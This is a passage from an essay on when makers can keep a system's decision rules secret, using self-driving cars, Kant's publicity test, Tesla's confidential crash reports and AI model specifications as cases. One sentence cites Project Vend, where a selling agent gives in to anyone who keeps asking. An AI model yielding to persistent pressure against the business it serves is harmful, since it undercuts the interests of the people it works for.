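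Katherine Strandburg has also questioned why companies make the argument. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, she recalls a feeling that it sometimes served "as an excuse" to avoid a debate about trade secrets, or about how hard an algorithm is to explain. Companies have a real interest in keeping competitors from copying their software, but that is a different interest from preventing abuse.

### Secrets a company could admit to

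Some legal systems keep a lenient rule partly out of public view. In 1984 the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to judge. He imagined putting the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, an arrangement he called acoustic separation. The public would hear that they must not commit crimes, and only the judges would hear that they should excuse someone who committed one under a serious threat. People would then resist threats as firmly as they could, and those who gave in would still get mercy.

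The equivalent on the road would be to tell pedestrians never to step in front of a moving car while secretly programming cars to brake if they do. Courts can keep the two rules partly separate because few people follow trials closely, but a car applies its decision rule in full view of the pedestrians who aren't supposed to know it.

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secrets of this kind in 1795. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he argued, if it depends on a principle that one couldn't announce without defeating its purpose. Applied to what a maker might hide, the test gives different answers:

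| What the maker hides | What it would have to admit | Does hiding it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Which cars are automated | Some cars here drive themselves, and we won't tell you which | Yes, while enough cars have human drivers |
| The rule that the car always brakes | Our cars always brake for you, but we want you to doubt it | No |
| An exact threshold | Our cars give way to people near the curb, and we won't tell you the distance | Yes, until people find it by trying |
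| A random draw | If you hesitate, the car sometimes goes first | Yes |

A policy can pass Kant's publicity test and still be unfair because, as Kant noted, someone with enough power has no need to hide unjust plans. For example, a company with thousands of cars could openly announce that it won't say which ones are self-driving, and cyclists could object only through the law.

### What companies disclose now

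Companies in the United States already keep a lot secret, though not mainly to prevent bullying. They have to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance to NHTSA, but they can mark details as confidential business information. In a letter published in June by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly did this. NHTSA's chief counsel rules on such claims, and the senators asked why the agency lets Tesla withhold so much. They also want companies to report how many miles their cars drive, because crash rates can't be calculated without that figure. Teoh and colleagues came across many blacked-out crash descriptions, so Tesla may differ from the others only in degree.

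The public can miss that driver assistance was active in a fatal crash. On December 7, 2025, a Tesla in Alabama left a highway, hit two trees and caught fire, killing the driver. Public reports never mentioned driver assistance, but Lambert (2026), in *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother*, matched the crash to a heavily redacted filing in which Tesla had told NHTSA that the system was "Verified Engaged" and the car was going 55 miles an hour. This doesn't establish that the software caused the crash, but a reporter or the driver's family would need to know the system was engaged in order to ask whether it did.

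The risk that people will game a system can't justify hiding whether a driver-assistance system was on during a crash, because knowing that doesn't help anyone push in front of a Tesla. Records of a machine's past behavior are therefore much safer to publish than the thresholds it will use in the future.

Companies that make AI models have been more open about their defaults. OpenAI first published its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, in 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Anthropic says it does this so people can tell which of Claude's behaviors are intended and which are mistakes. The constitution even explains a cautious default that people might want to get around. Claude is meant to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message, and to refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million meant harm. Knowing this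 doesn't help that one person much, because the refusal doesn't depend on who is asking.

The constitution also lets businesses have Claude keep their instructions confidential, but Claude should not deny having instructions and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A shop using Claude to haggle could therefore hide its lowest price but not the fact that customers are dealing with an AI. Project Vend suggests that hiding the price would do little to protect a seller whose agent gives in to anyone who keeps asking.

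Makers can also disclose a rule only to a regulator. This suits exact thresholds. An inspector who knows that a car should give way at 1.2 meters from the curb can check whether it does, while pedestrians can't look the number up. But the public then has to trust the regulator to act on what it knows. NHTSA had Tesla's filing on the Alabama crash, and other Tesla owners learned nothing from that. It would be better to publish a distance at which the car is certain to give way, say one meter, and tell only the regulator how much farther out it sometimes yields. People with a right to cross would then know where to stand, and someone testing the car's limits would gain little, because they could learn only that it sometimes yields farther out than promised.
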